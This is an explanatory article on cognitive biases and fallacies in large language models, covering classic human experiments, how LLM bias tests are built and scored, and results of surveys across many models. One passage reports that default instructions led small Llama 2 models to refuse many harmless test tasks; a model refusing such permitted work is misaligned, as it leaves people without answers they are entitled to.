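# Cognitive biases and logical fallacies in large language models: what the tests show and what they imply for deployment

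## What cognitive biases and logical fallacies are

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect the answer. A logical fallacy is an argument whose premises do not support its conclusion, though they may seem to. Psychologists have run experiments on cognitive biases since the early 1970s, and philosophers have collected fallacies since Aristotle. Both subjects now matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the models learn from human writing, and people ask them for estimates, advice and assessments of arguments. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) counts cognitive biases among the models' fundamental failures. Many of the tests come straight from experiments on people. One of the best known is about a fictitious woman called Linda.

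### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option.

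No description of Linda can make that answer right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women who fit the description work as bank tellers, at most 5 of them can be feminist bank tellers. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because the probability of B given A is never greater than 1. This is the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles what they have in front of them, a shortcut known as the representativeness heuristic. They asked 88 other students to rank the statements by how well Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% ranked feminist above feminist bank teller and feminist bank teller above bank teller. The average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated almost perfectly (0.98). Psychologists call the error the conjunction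 fallacy, but it is a cognitive bias because the task contains no argument. The character sketch leads people to break a rule of probability that holds whatever the sketch says.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to eliminate the error and found that the 85% rate depended on the wording and the respondents. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so a new group of 119 rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense. Even so, 82% rated the conjunction higher. Rewording the simple statement as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" lowered the rate to 57%, and asking students which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize lowered it to 56%. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale.

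### Anchoring and the framing effect

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward an irrelevant number seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports the 1974 experiment that made it famous. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, who said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

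An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people multiply the first few numbers, adjust upward from there, and stop too soon.

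The framing effect is a change in choice when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the cautious programme would save 200 people for certain, while the risky one had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the cautious programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the cautious programme, while the risky one had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the cautious programme. Both groups faced the same choice, because 200 of the 600 people survive if 400 die.

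Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal mainly to how people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved adds slightly less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each additional death also feels slightly less bad than the one before, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. People therefore tend to play safe when a question mentions survivors and to gamble when it mentions deaths.

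### Valid and invalid arguments

Logical fallacies call for a different kind of test, because the thing to judge is an argument. An argument is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. The valid pattern called modus ponens differs only slightly from the invalid pattern called affirming the consequent:

| | Modus ponens (valid) | Affirming the consequent (invalid) |
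|---|---|---|
| Premise | If A, then B | If A, then B |
| Premise | A | B |
| Conclusion | B | A |
| Example | If the power is out, the lamp is dark. The power is out. So the lamp is dark. | If the power is out, the lamp is dark. The lamp is dark. So the power is out. |

The argument in the right-hand column is invalid because the lamp could be dark for another reason, such as a burned-out bulb. The argument is appealing because a dark lamp is some evidence of a power cut, and in everyday life people often reason well from effects to likely causes. The mistake is to treat the conclusion as if the premises guaranteed it.

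Affirming the consequent is a formal fallacy, meaning the error is visible in the argument's form alone. LibreTexts' *Formal vs. Informal Fallacies* illustrates this with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll: if toves are brillig, then toves are slithy; toves are slithy; therefore, toves are brillig. A reader who doesn't know what a tove is can still see that the conclusion does not follow.

An informal fallacy depends on content or context, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inspecting the logical form usually will not reveal it. An ad hominem argument, for example, attacks the speaker instead of the claim: "Her study of the drug must be wrong, because she has been divorced twice." Her divorces have no bearing on the study. But "we should give his testimony less weight, because he has lied under oath" is a reasonable argument, even though it also uses a fact about a person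 to cast doubt on what the person says. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the fact about the person is relevant to the claim. Philosophers still dispute how to classify fallacies, and some of them include the power to mislead in the definition. The logician Douglas Walton, cited in *Notes to Fallacies* (Hansen, 2024), holds that a fallacy is an argument that seems to be correct but is not.

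A cognitive bias can make someone accept a fallacy. For example, the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" is invalid even though each sentence is true, because the same reasoning would show that cows are flowers. People who accept the argument because they already believe that roses are flowers display belief bias, which is judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

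### Errors that are not cognitive biases

A wrong answer is not always evidence of a cognitive bias. If the subjects in the wheel-of-fortune experiment had guessed at random, their estimates would have varied widely, but the groups that saw 10 and 65 would have had about the same median, because random errors have no common direction. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between an average judgment and a true value or norm, and warns researchers against mistaking random error for a pattern.

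Cognitive bias also differs from factual ignorance. Few of the subjects would have known the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and ignorance alone would have made both groups' estimates inaccurate, but it would not have put them 20 points apart. That gap is the evidence for anchoring, whatever the true percentage was. Gigerenzer compares ignorance to English speakers making grammatical mistakes in French. They lack knowledge, and nobody would call that an illusion of the mind.

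When most people hear that an AI system is "biased", they think of social prejudice. A model that writes about doctors as men and nurses as women is unfair, but it can do this without breaking any rule of logic or probability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, distinguish the biases about people and morals that models absorb from biases in reasoning. The two can occur together. The Linda problem relies on the stereotype that a feminist would never work in a bank, but the common wrong answer would break the conjunction rule even if the stereotype were accurate.

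### The dispute over standards

Calling a judgment biased assumes a standard of correct reasoning. The standard is logic for affirming the consequent, probability theory for the Linda problem, and expected utility theory for the disease problem. Under expected utility theory, a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome (its worth to that person) by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

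These standards leave room for different answers. People who know different things can reasonably assign different probabilities to Linda being a bank teller, but none of them should assign a higher probability to the conjunction. If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, the cautious programme is worth u(200) and the risky one is worth ⅓ × u(600) + ⅔ × u(0). Either may be worth more, depending on the person's values. But each programme's value is the same in both versions of the question, so changing "saved" to "die" should not reverse the person's preference.

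The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected for decades that researchers apply such standards without asking how people understood the question. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) applies this objection to the Linda problem. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, conceivable or well supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were about mathematical probability. A sensible listener may therefore take the question to be about plausibility, and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character.

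To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases the students produced were mathematical. Twenty other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none of these students broke the rule.

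The contrast is striking, but the groups were small and the two versions differ in more than one word. The students who dealt with frequencies gave numbers, while those who dealt with probabilities gave rankings. Based on other experiments, Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves attribute about 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points between such versions to the change in response format. Tversky and Kahneman instead argued that counting individuals helps people notice that one group is part of the other. Their betting question also counts against the objection that "probable" is ambiguous, because it did not contain that word and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result, but the rest looks like real error. Anchoring is harder to explain as a sensible reading of the question. Subjects might take a number that an experimenter mentions as a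 hint, but in this case they had watched a wheel produce it.

More broadly, Gigerenzer questions whether the errors do people any harm. According to a review he cites, hundreds of studies of the disease problem and similar framing effects have produced little evidence that people who respond to framing are worse off for it, although he grants that missing evidence of harm does not prove harmlessness. In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), which he describes as a contestant's view, he proposes judging a mental shortcut by how well it works where people use it. He calls this ecological rationality, and holds that many supposed biases are signs of intelligence.

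The same dispute applies to machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count an agent, human or artificial, as rational if it reasons by the rules of logic and probability. But a language model that picks the feminist bank teller may have learned the everyday sense of "probable" from ordinary text, so we cannot tell from its choice alone whether it misjudged a probability or answered a question about plausibility.

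### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but it may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, teaches the model to answer instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then rewards the kinds of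 responses that human raters prefer.

How the software picks each token depends on a setting called the sampling temperature. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the leading token comes up about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero the software almost always takes the leader. At ordinary settings, then, the same question can draw different answers from the same model. Such variation is called inconsistency, and a single answer cannot separate it from bias.

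Training leads reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning, sometimes at great length, before they answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, and each new token depends on the text so far, so a written calculation can change the conclusion that follows it.

There is good reason to expect human errors from language models, because they learn from text written by people who anchor, respond to framing and affirm the consequent. Song and colleagues add that biased raters may reward biased answers during RLHF. But models may also perform differently from people. They aren't subject to the five-second limit or the fatigue that can affect a student in an experiment. The Linda problem and its solution appear in countless textbooks, so a model may reproduce the right answer from its training data without applying the conjunction rule. A model's construction may also cause errors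 that don't come from human writing, such as a sensitivity to the order of information. When Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave classic puzzles to seven models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2), most of the wrong answers were not the ones that people typically give. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 survey by Song and colleagues still describes both mistakes that resemble human biases and mistakes that people would normally avoid.

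## How a bias test for a language model is built and scored

Researchers test language models for cognitive biases in two main ways. They either set a problem with a known right answer and check whether the model makes the mistake people usually make, or ask the same question in two versions that differ only in something irrelevant and measure how much the answer changes. Either method can produce results that look like a bias but have another cause, so the details of how a test is built and scored matter.

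### Problems with a known answer

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave an early OpenAI model twelve vignettes (short written scenarios that end in a question or a choice) from the psychological literature. They graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether it was human-like, meaning either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. If a problem offered only the correct answer and the usual human error, they added a third option so that the model could also make a different mistake.

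GPT-3 solved six of the problems and made the usual human error on the other six. It chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs $0.05, but GPT-3 answered $0.10, as many people do.

The model did solve Wason's card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to turn over the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right cards are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people turn over A and 4 instead, though nothing behind the 4 can break the rule.

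All twelve answers therefore counted as human-like, but half of them qualified because they were correct, including the answer to the card task, where GPT-3 did better than most people. GPT-3 is also long obsolete. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) cites tests in which GPT-4 outperformed people on the Linda and bat-and-ball problems.

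Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used the same two dimensions but also read the reasoning that came with each answer. The card task can illustrate all four cells of their grid:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Sound reasoning leads to A and 7 | The usual human error: A and 4 |
| Not human-like | Faulty reasoning happens to end in A and 7 | Any other error, such as A and K |

Grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change a model's score considerably. In one set of tests of 2023 models, Google's Bard gave the right final answer in 59% of runs, but in 23% of runs it did so after faulty reasoning. The opposite happened on an easier version of the card task, where Bard's explanation correctly identified two cards but its final answer named only one.

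Tests of resistance to fallacious arguments also start from a known answer. One measure, LFR@k, is the share of eligible cases in which a model has not switched to the wrong answer after k fallacious arguments. But many decisions have no known answer. For example, nobody knows exactly what share of a marketing budget should go to social media, so researchers can't tell from a single reply of 60% whether a model is biased. They need to compare it with the model's reply to a second version of the question.

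### From a scenario to a scored answer

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, automated the writing of such pairs. They produced 30,000 tests for 30 biases and gave them to 20 models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, finding evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. Their anchoring test shows how the generator works:

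1. GPT-4o wrote 200 scenarios, covering eight managerial jobs in each of 25 industry groups. In one of them, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company is planning to launch a service package on social media. The researchers read all 200 and replaced those for three industry groups that contained implausible ones.
2. The researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias. Both anchoring templates describe a manager who has to allocate a resource, and offer 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment template adds one question, which asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.
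3. GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates with details that fit the scenario. Where both templates had the same gap, the software copied the text from one to the other, so that the details could not drift apart. A separate generator supplied the anchor, which was 87 in this case.
4. The model under test answered the control and treatment prompts in separate calls, so it never saw both versions together. It could reason freely before choosing. A follow-up call showed the same model its written answer and the list of options, and asked it to extract the option it had chosen.
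5. A formula turned the two choices into a score between −1 and +1.

The researchers checked 300 of the finished tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. Their formula is

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|),

where a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and y₁ and y₂ are reference points on the answer scale. The factor k is +1 or −1 and corrects for the direction in which the options run. If both reference points were the anchor, for example, the score with k = +1 would be positive whenever the treatment answer was closer to the anchor than the control answer. Most of the tests use a simpler form, with both reference points at zero:

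m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂).

The formula divides by the larger answer, so a shift of a given size affects the score more at the low end of the scale. With k = −1, which makes a rise positive, a move from option 4 to 6 scores 0.33 and a move from option 9 to 11 scores 0.18.

### The signed bias score

A more uniform measure appears in Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether longer reasoning reduces bias. It reuses 30 of the tests by Malberg and colleagues but scores them with

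s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1).

Here μC is the mean option number chosen over repeated runs of the control prompt, and μT is the same mean for the treatment prompt. The number of options is n, so the largest possible shift is n − 1 and the score s lies between −1 and +1. The direction parameter k is +1 if the human bias would raise the option number and −1 if it would lower it. A positive score means the treatment shifted the model's choices in the direction of the human bias.

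Suppose, as an illustration, that a test has an 11-point scale and k = +1, and that the mean answer is 4 for the control prompt and 6 for the treatment prompt. Then

s = 1 × (6 − 4) / (11 − 1) = +0.20.

The treatment moved the answer by a fifth of the scale, in the direction of the human bias. A move from 9 to 11 would give the same score.

Averaging signed scores can hide bias. If one test gives 0.20 and a second gives −0.20, the scores average to zero and the model looks unbiased, although the irrelevant feature moved its answer both times. The bias magnitude |s| ignores direction and averages 0.20 over the two tests. Scores for different biases can also cancel, for example when a model moves strongly toward anchors but responds to framing just as strongly in the opposite direction from humans. A report on a model should therefore give the average signed score, the average magnitude, and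 the signed score for each bias separately.

An absolute score computed from single answers can also mislead, because it mixes bias with inconsistency. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline program that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 models, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. To correct for this, testers can average repeated answers to each prompt before dropping the sign, as Kraishan did with ten runs per prompt.

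Repeating a prompt and averaging the answers reduces false bias but does not remove it completely. Suppose the treatment has no effect, but a model's answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 options on an 11-point scale. By a rough calculation, single answers would then produce an average bias magnitude of about 0.17, and means of ten answers about 0.05.

### Repeated answers and independent evidence

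Malberg and colleagues took one answer to each prompt at a temperature of 0, where the model almost always picks the most probable token. This requires few model calls and makes a test easy to reproduce, but it can exaggerate a small effect or hide a large one. For example, if a model must name one of two options immediately, a treatment that lowers the probability of the cautious option from 51% to 49% flips the answer, while one that raises it from 55% to 95% leaves the answer the same.

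Sampling at a higher temperature, or reading the probabilities directly, avoids this problem. In the journal version of their paper, Binz and Schulz (2023) used the log-odds ratio to compare GPT-3's probability of choosing an option in two equivalent problems. If a model chooses an option 60% of the time under one description and 40% under the other, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.81. A model unaffected by the description would score 0.

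However, repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking a variety of them. Kraishan's study made 12,350 calls to seven models but used only five tests for each bias. Its average score for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, came from roughly 1,700 answers. That average was −0.586, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.914 to +0.031. The interval is so wide because the models' scores differed between the five tests. More runs would measure the answers to those tests more precisely, but would reveal little about how the models would answer a different one.

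Kraishan therefore averaged the scores for each test, then compared the five averages with zero. With five independent values, a t statistic has to exceed about 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. With thousands of independent answers, the threshold would be only 1.96, so counting every run as separate evidence would make weak results look significant.

Malberg and colleagues did better on this point, with 1,000 tests per bias in 200 scenarios, but all the tests of a given bias use the same design. Their results are good evidence of how a model responds to that design across many industries, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a different test of the same bias.

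Lin warns that a model's earlier answers in a conversation can affect its later ones, and advises researchers to start a new conversation for each response.

### Option order and missing answers

Language models tend to favor options because of their position in a list. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a randomly selected half of their tests, so that a preference for the first option would roughly cancel out over the whole set, though it can still distort any single test. Reversal can also cause scoring errors. On an 11-point scale, the third option in the reversed list is the ninth in the original, so a scorer who forgot to convert it would record a six-step shift when the answer had not changed.

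Missing answers are harder to handle. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 42% of the runs by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, chose no usable option in 33% of the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Leaving out these cases can make a model look less biased than it is, because it may refuse mostly when the treatment would have swayed it. A test should therefore report the share of missing answers next to the bias score, separately for control and treatment prompts.

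Changing the setup to get more answers also means that the model is no longer tested in the configuration users get by default. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi removed the default instructions from the two smaller Llama 2 models because those instructions led the models to refuse many of the tasks. The models then answered.

Some missing answers are only formatting errors. Kraishan obtained a usable choice from 99.4% of the analyzed responses, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Instruct gave a raw quantity instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses, mostly on anchoring tests. Software that takes the first number it finds could record the anchor as the model's choice. Kraishan's program looked for the required answer format first and accepted only numbers within the range of options.

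### Contamination by famous problems

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can lead a model to repeat a common mistake as easily as the textbook answer. Binz and Schulz suspected contamination in their own results and altered several of the vignettes to check for it.

GPT-3 solved the card task when the prompt listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed them as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the usual human one. They also changed the bat-and-ball problem to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, and GPT-3 still put the price of the ball at $0.10. If a model gives the same answer after the question stops making sense, the answer probably comes from the familiar text of the problem.

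The obvious remedy is to use new questions. For the second half of their study, Binz and Schulz switched to experiments with computer-generated prompts, and Malberg and colleagues used templates for the same purpose. But once new questions are published, they can end up in the training data of later models. Malberg and colleagues published their tests in 2024 and asked others not to train models on them. Kraishan drew on those tests in 2026 to study models released in 2025 or later, whose developers may have come across them, deliberately or not. Where the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. Otherwise they have to keep some tests private or write new ones for each generation of models.

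### Do both versions carry the same information?

A shift between control and treatment answers is evidence of bias only if a perfect reasoner would answer both prompts the same way. Kraishan makes this assumption explicit, stating that the two versions of a test carry the same decision-relevant information. Malberg and colleagues' framing test meets this condition because the treatment prompt gives the same fact as the control prompt with the percentage reversed, such as 10% of deliveries arriving late instead of 90% arriving on time.

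In the loss-aversion test, the model chooses between a certain gain of a and a gamble with a one-half chance of winning λa and a one-half chance of losing a, where λ is greater than 2. The control and treatment prompts list the same two options in opposite order. A model that always prefers the certain gain gets the highest possible score for loss aversion, because its answer moves from one end of the scale to the other between the two prompts. A model that always prefers the gamble gets the lowest score, and one that always picks the option listed first scores zero.

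In this test, then, the score measures a steady preference and not the influence of an irrelevant feature. Whether the preference is a mistake depends on the stakes. The expected value of the gamble is

½ × λa − ½ × a = (λ − 1)a/2,

which exceeds the certain gain of a only if λ is greater than 3. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as the more profitable option in expectation, but their condition that λ be greater than 2 does not guarantee this. At λ = 2.5 the gamble is worth 0.75a on average, and a model that took the certain gain would lose points for choosing the better option. At λ = 4 the gamble is worth 1.5a, and a model that simply maximized expected value would score −1. Kraishan acknowledges that such a model would produce the strongly negative scores found in the 2026 study. Those scores are therefore poor evidence of a reversed bias. Even the cautious choice at λ = 4 can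 be reasonable for someone who would be badly hurt by the loss.

Several of the other tests change the relevant information too:

- For risk compensation, the tendency to offset safety measures with riskier behavior, the treatment prompt announces a new regulation that reduces the risk of an option. Becoming more willing to choose an option that is now safer is not necessarily an error.
- For the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, the treatment prompt adds a recent example of the outcome. An example is some evidence that the outcome occurs, so a small increase in the estimate may be justified.
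- For the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, the treatment prompt reveals by how much similar projects overran. Here a good reasoner should change the estimate, and the error is to change it too little.

A researcher can catch such problems by working out the best answer to each version before running the test. If the best answers differ, the score should measure how far the model's shift is from the justified shift, not from zero. The justified shift is easy to work out for a gamble with stated odds, but much harder for a recent example of a business failure, because nobody knows exactly how much the example should count.

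### Are human tests fair to machines?

Some researchers doubt that tests designed for people can reveal what a machine can do. A person may have an ability but fail a test of it because the instructions are confusing, and a machine may fail for equally superficial reasons. On this view, comparisons should be "species-fair", with tests adapted to the person or machine being tested. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that if the purpose of language models is to produce human-like language, tasks designed for humans may be the best way to evaluate their output.

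Lin objects that psychological tests assume the test taker processes information roughly as people do, and language models may not. Two systems can produce the same result in different ways, as a digital and a mechanical clock both tell the time. A model whose estimates move toward an anchor may therefore have nothing like the human habit of adjusting a first guess and stopping too soon. Giving people and models the same wording also doesn't guarantee an equal test. According to Lin, adding "let's think step by step" improved language models' performance on reasoning tasks but not people's.

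The objection is strong against claims about how models think, but much weaker against claims about what they do. If an irrelevant number changes the budget a model recommends, the company relying on that recommendation has a problem, whatever the mechanism. Lin also holds that a model's output should respond to relevant changes in a task and not to irrelevant ones. Researchers can test this with control and treatment prompts, without a theory of the human mind.

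Some tests depend on the model resembling a person. To measure social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself favorably, Malberg and colleagues ask a model whether statements about admirable or embarrassing behavior are true of it. They tell it either that its answer is confidential or that the public can link the answer to it. They dropped 17 of the original questionnaire's 33 statements because these concerned emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that do not apply to language models. The remaining 16 still ask the model to describe itself, and it is unclear what would make such a description true. Their anchoring test avoids this problem because a recommended budget can be judged without deciding what the model is.

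In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) argued in response to Binz and Schulz that the psychological study of such models has to go beyond human biases. A test that varies an anchor can detect a shift in either direction, but only if the anchor caused it. If a model's answer depends on a feature that no psychologist had reason to vary, such as a typing error or the punctuation of the options, tests copied from human experiments will miss that dependence.

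## Which cognitive biases large surveys have found

Three large surveys, published between 2024 and 2026, each tested at least a dozen language models for a range of cognitive biases. All three found framing effects in the same direction as in humans. Their results differ on anchoring, loss aversion, and whether larger models are less biased. Much of the difference arises because researchers have used very different questions to test for the same bias.

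### Early tests on single models

The first experiments were small. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tested two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, on 164 programming problems. The framing test put an unrelated function above each problem. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the function and between 2.4% and 10.6% with it, depending on the function's last line. On average, it copied that line into 81% of its answers. The anchoring test instead put a faulty solution to the same problem above each one, and Codex often included parts of it in its own solution. When the prompt also supplied at least one correct line, 32% to 61% of the answers contained a loop that did not belong there.

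These tests only loosely resemble the human experiments. None of the problems described the same outcome as both a gain and a loss, and a model trained to continue program files can be expected, to some extent, to repeat what a file already contains. The errors could still be harmful. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for code that deletes only the files that use every software package on a list. When the list had three or more packages, the code deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of the prompts.

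They also gave GPT-3 an anchoring test closer to the original, with 14 factual questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, each preceded by a statement that the answer was above or below a certain number. The number was 20% or 50% away from the correct answer. Of the 56 answers, 20 moved toward the anchor, 6 moved away from it, 7 did not change, and 23 were gibberish. Even the 20 are weak evidence of bias, because a true statement that the river is longer than 1,000 miles gives information about its length, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no anchoring in GPT-3, although the same model did show priming, in which earlier words influence later responses.

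On the disease problem, GPT-3 behaved much as people do. It chose the risky programme far more often when the options mentioned deaths than when they mentioned lives saved. But when Jones and Steinhardt raised the probability that the risky programme would succeed, GPT-3 chose it with both wordings.

GPT-3 made the usual human error on six of the twelve vignettes in the study by Binz and Schulz. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that such intuitive errors had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Findings about a single model could go out of date quickly, so researchers began to test many models at once.

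### Thirty biases in 20 models

Malberg and colleagues started from a list of 188 human biases, ranked them by how many publications on management mention them, and built tests for 30 near the top. Their 20 models were current in 2024. On their scale from −1 to +1, positive scores are shifts in the human direction. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Bias | Meaning | Average | Lowest | Highest |
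|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Seeking information that cannot affect the decision | 0.54 | 0.29 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.70 (three models) |
| Survivorship bias | Learning from successes while overlooking failures | 0.41 | −0.01 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.82 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Anchoring | Moving an estimate toward an irrelevant number | 0.39 | −0.05 (WizardLM-2 7B) | 0.67 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Loss aversion | Weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | 0.33 | 0.00 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.73 (WizardLM-2 8x22B) |
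| Bandwagon effect | Following the majority | 0.33 | 0.01 (Mistral Small) | 0.80 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Being more impatient about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay later on | 0.24 | 0.00 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.80 (Phi-3.5) |

The framing effect averaged 0.41 and varied less across models than most biases did, with at least 17 of the 20 models scoring between 0.35 and 0.53. In-group bias, the tendency to favor one's own group, had the same average, but GPT-4o scored 0.00 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85, so the average is misleading as a description of language models in general.

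The main finding, that each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, is therefore a modest claim. GPT-4o scored 0.00 on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and 0.06 on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

Two of the biases were strongly reversed on average: status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. Malberg and colleagues interpret the negative scores on both as a preference for change. GPT-4o's largest score in magnitude, 0.84, was on the disposition effect. A test that counted only human-like errors would have missed these reversals.

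Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's average bias magnitude and either its size or its general capability, which they measured by performance on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on competing answers. They describe the two Gemini models as the least biased of the highly capable ones. But the 20 averages are close together and come from single answers, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing between models.

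### What the range from 17.8% to 57.3% counts

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, ran the largest of the surveys, testing 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, 20 to 40 for each bias. A program filled each template with 25 sets of details, producing 5,500 scenarios. Each scenario had five versions that differed in how much the prompt explained, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They gave these prompts to 25 models at one temperature and to the other 20 at several, and collected 2,887,500 responses.

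The models answered in their own words. A program searched each response for wording close to one of the answer options, took account of positive and negative words nearby, and classified the response as biased, unbiased or unrelated. A model's susceptibility is the share of all its responses that the program classified as biased, averaged over the eight biases. Susceptibility ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba.

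The range does not mean that an irrelevant feature changed up to 57.3% of the answers, because there were no control prompts to show how often a model would have chosen the "biased" option without that feature. Guessing can also produce a high share. In one example, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you have to decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would give a biased answer two-thirds of the time. Unrelated responses lower the share, because they count in the total but never as biased.

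The rates for individual biases differ more than the rates for most models. Averaged over the 45 models and the five levels of detail, the share of biased responses was:

| Bias | Share of biased responses |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | 53% |
| Framing | 47% |
| Overattribution (explaining behavior by character and not circumstances) | 43% |
| Prospect theory (avoiding a possible loss despite a better average return) | 40% |
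| Interpretation (reading something good or bad into an ambiguous situation) | 39% |
| Anchoring | 37% |
| Availability | 17% |
| Confirmation | 12% |

How informative these numbers are depends on the questions. The framing example is a good one because it has a correct answer. One surgeon has a mortality rate of 11% and another has a success rate of 83%. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so picking the second is a mistake.

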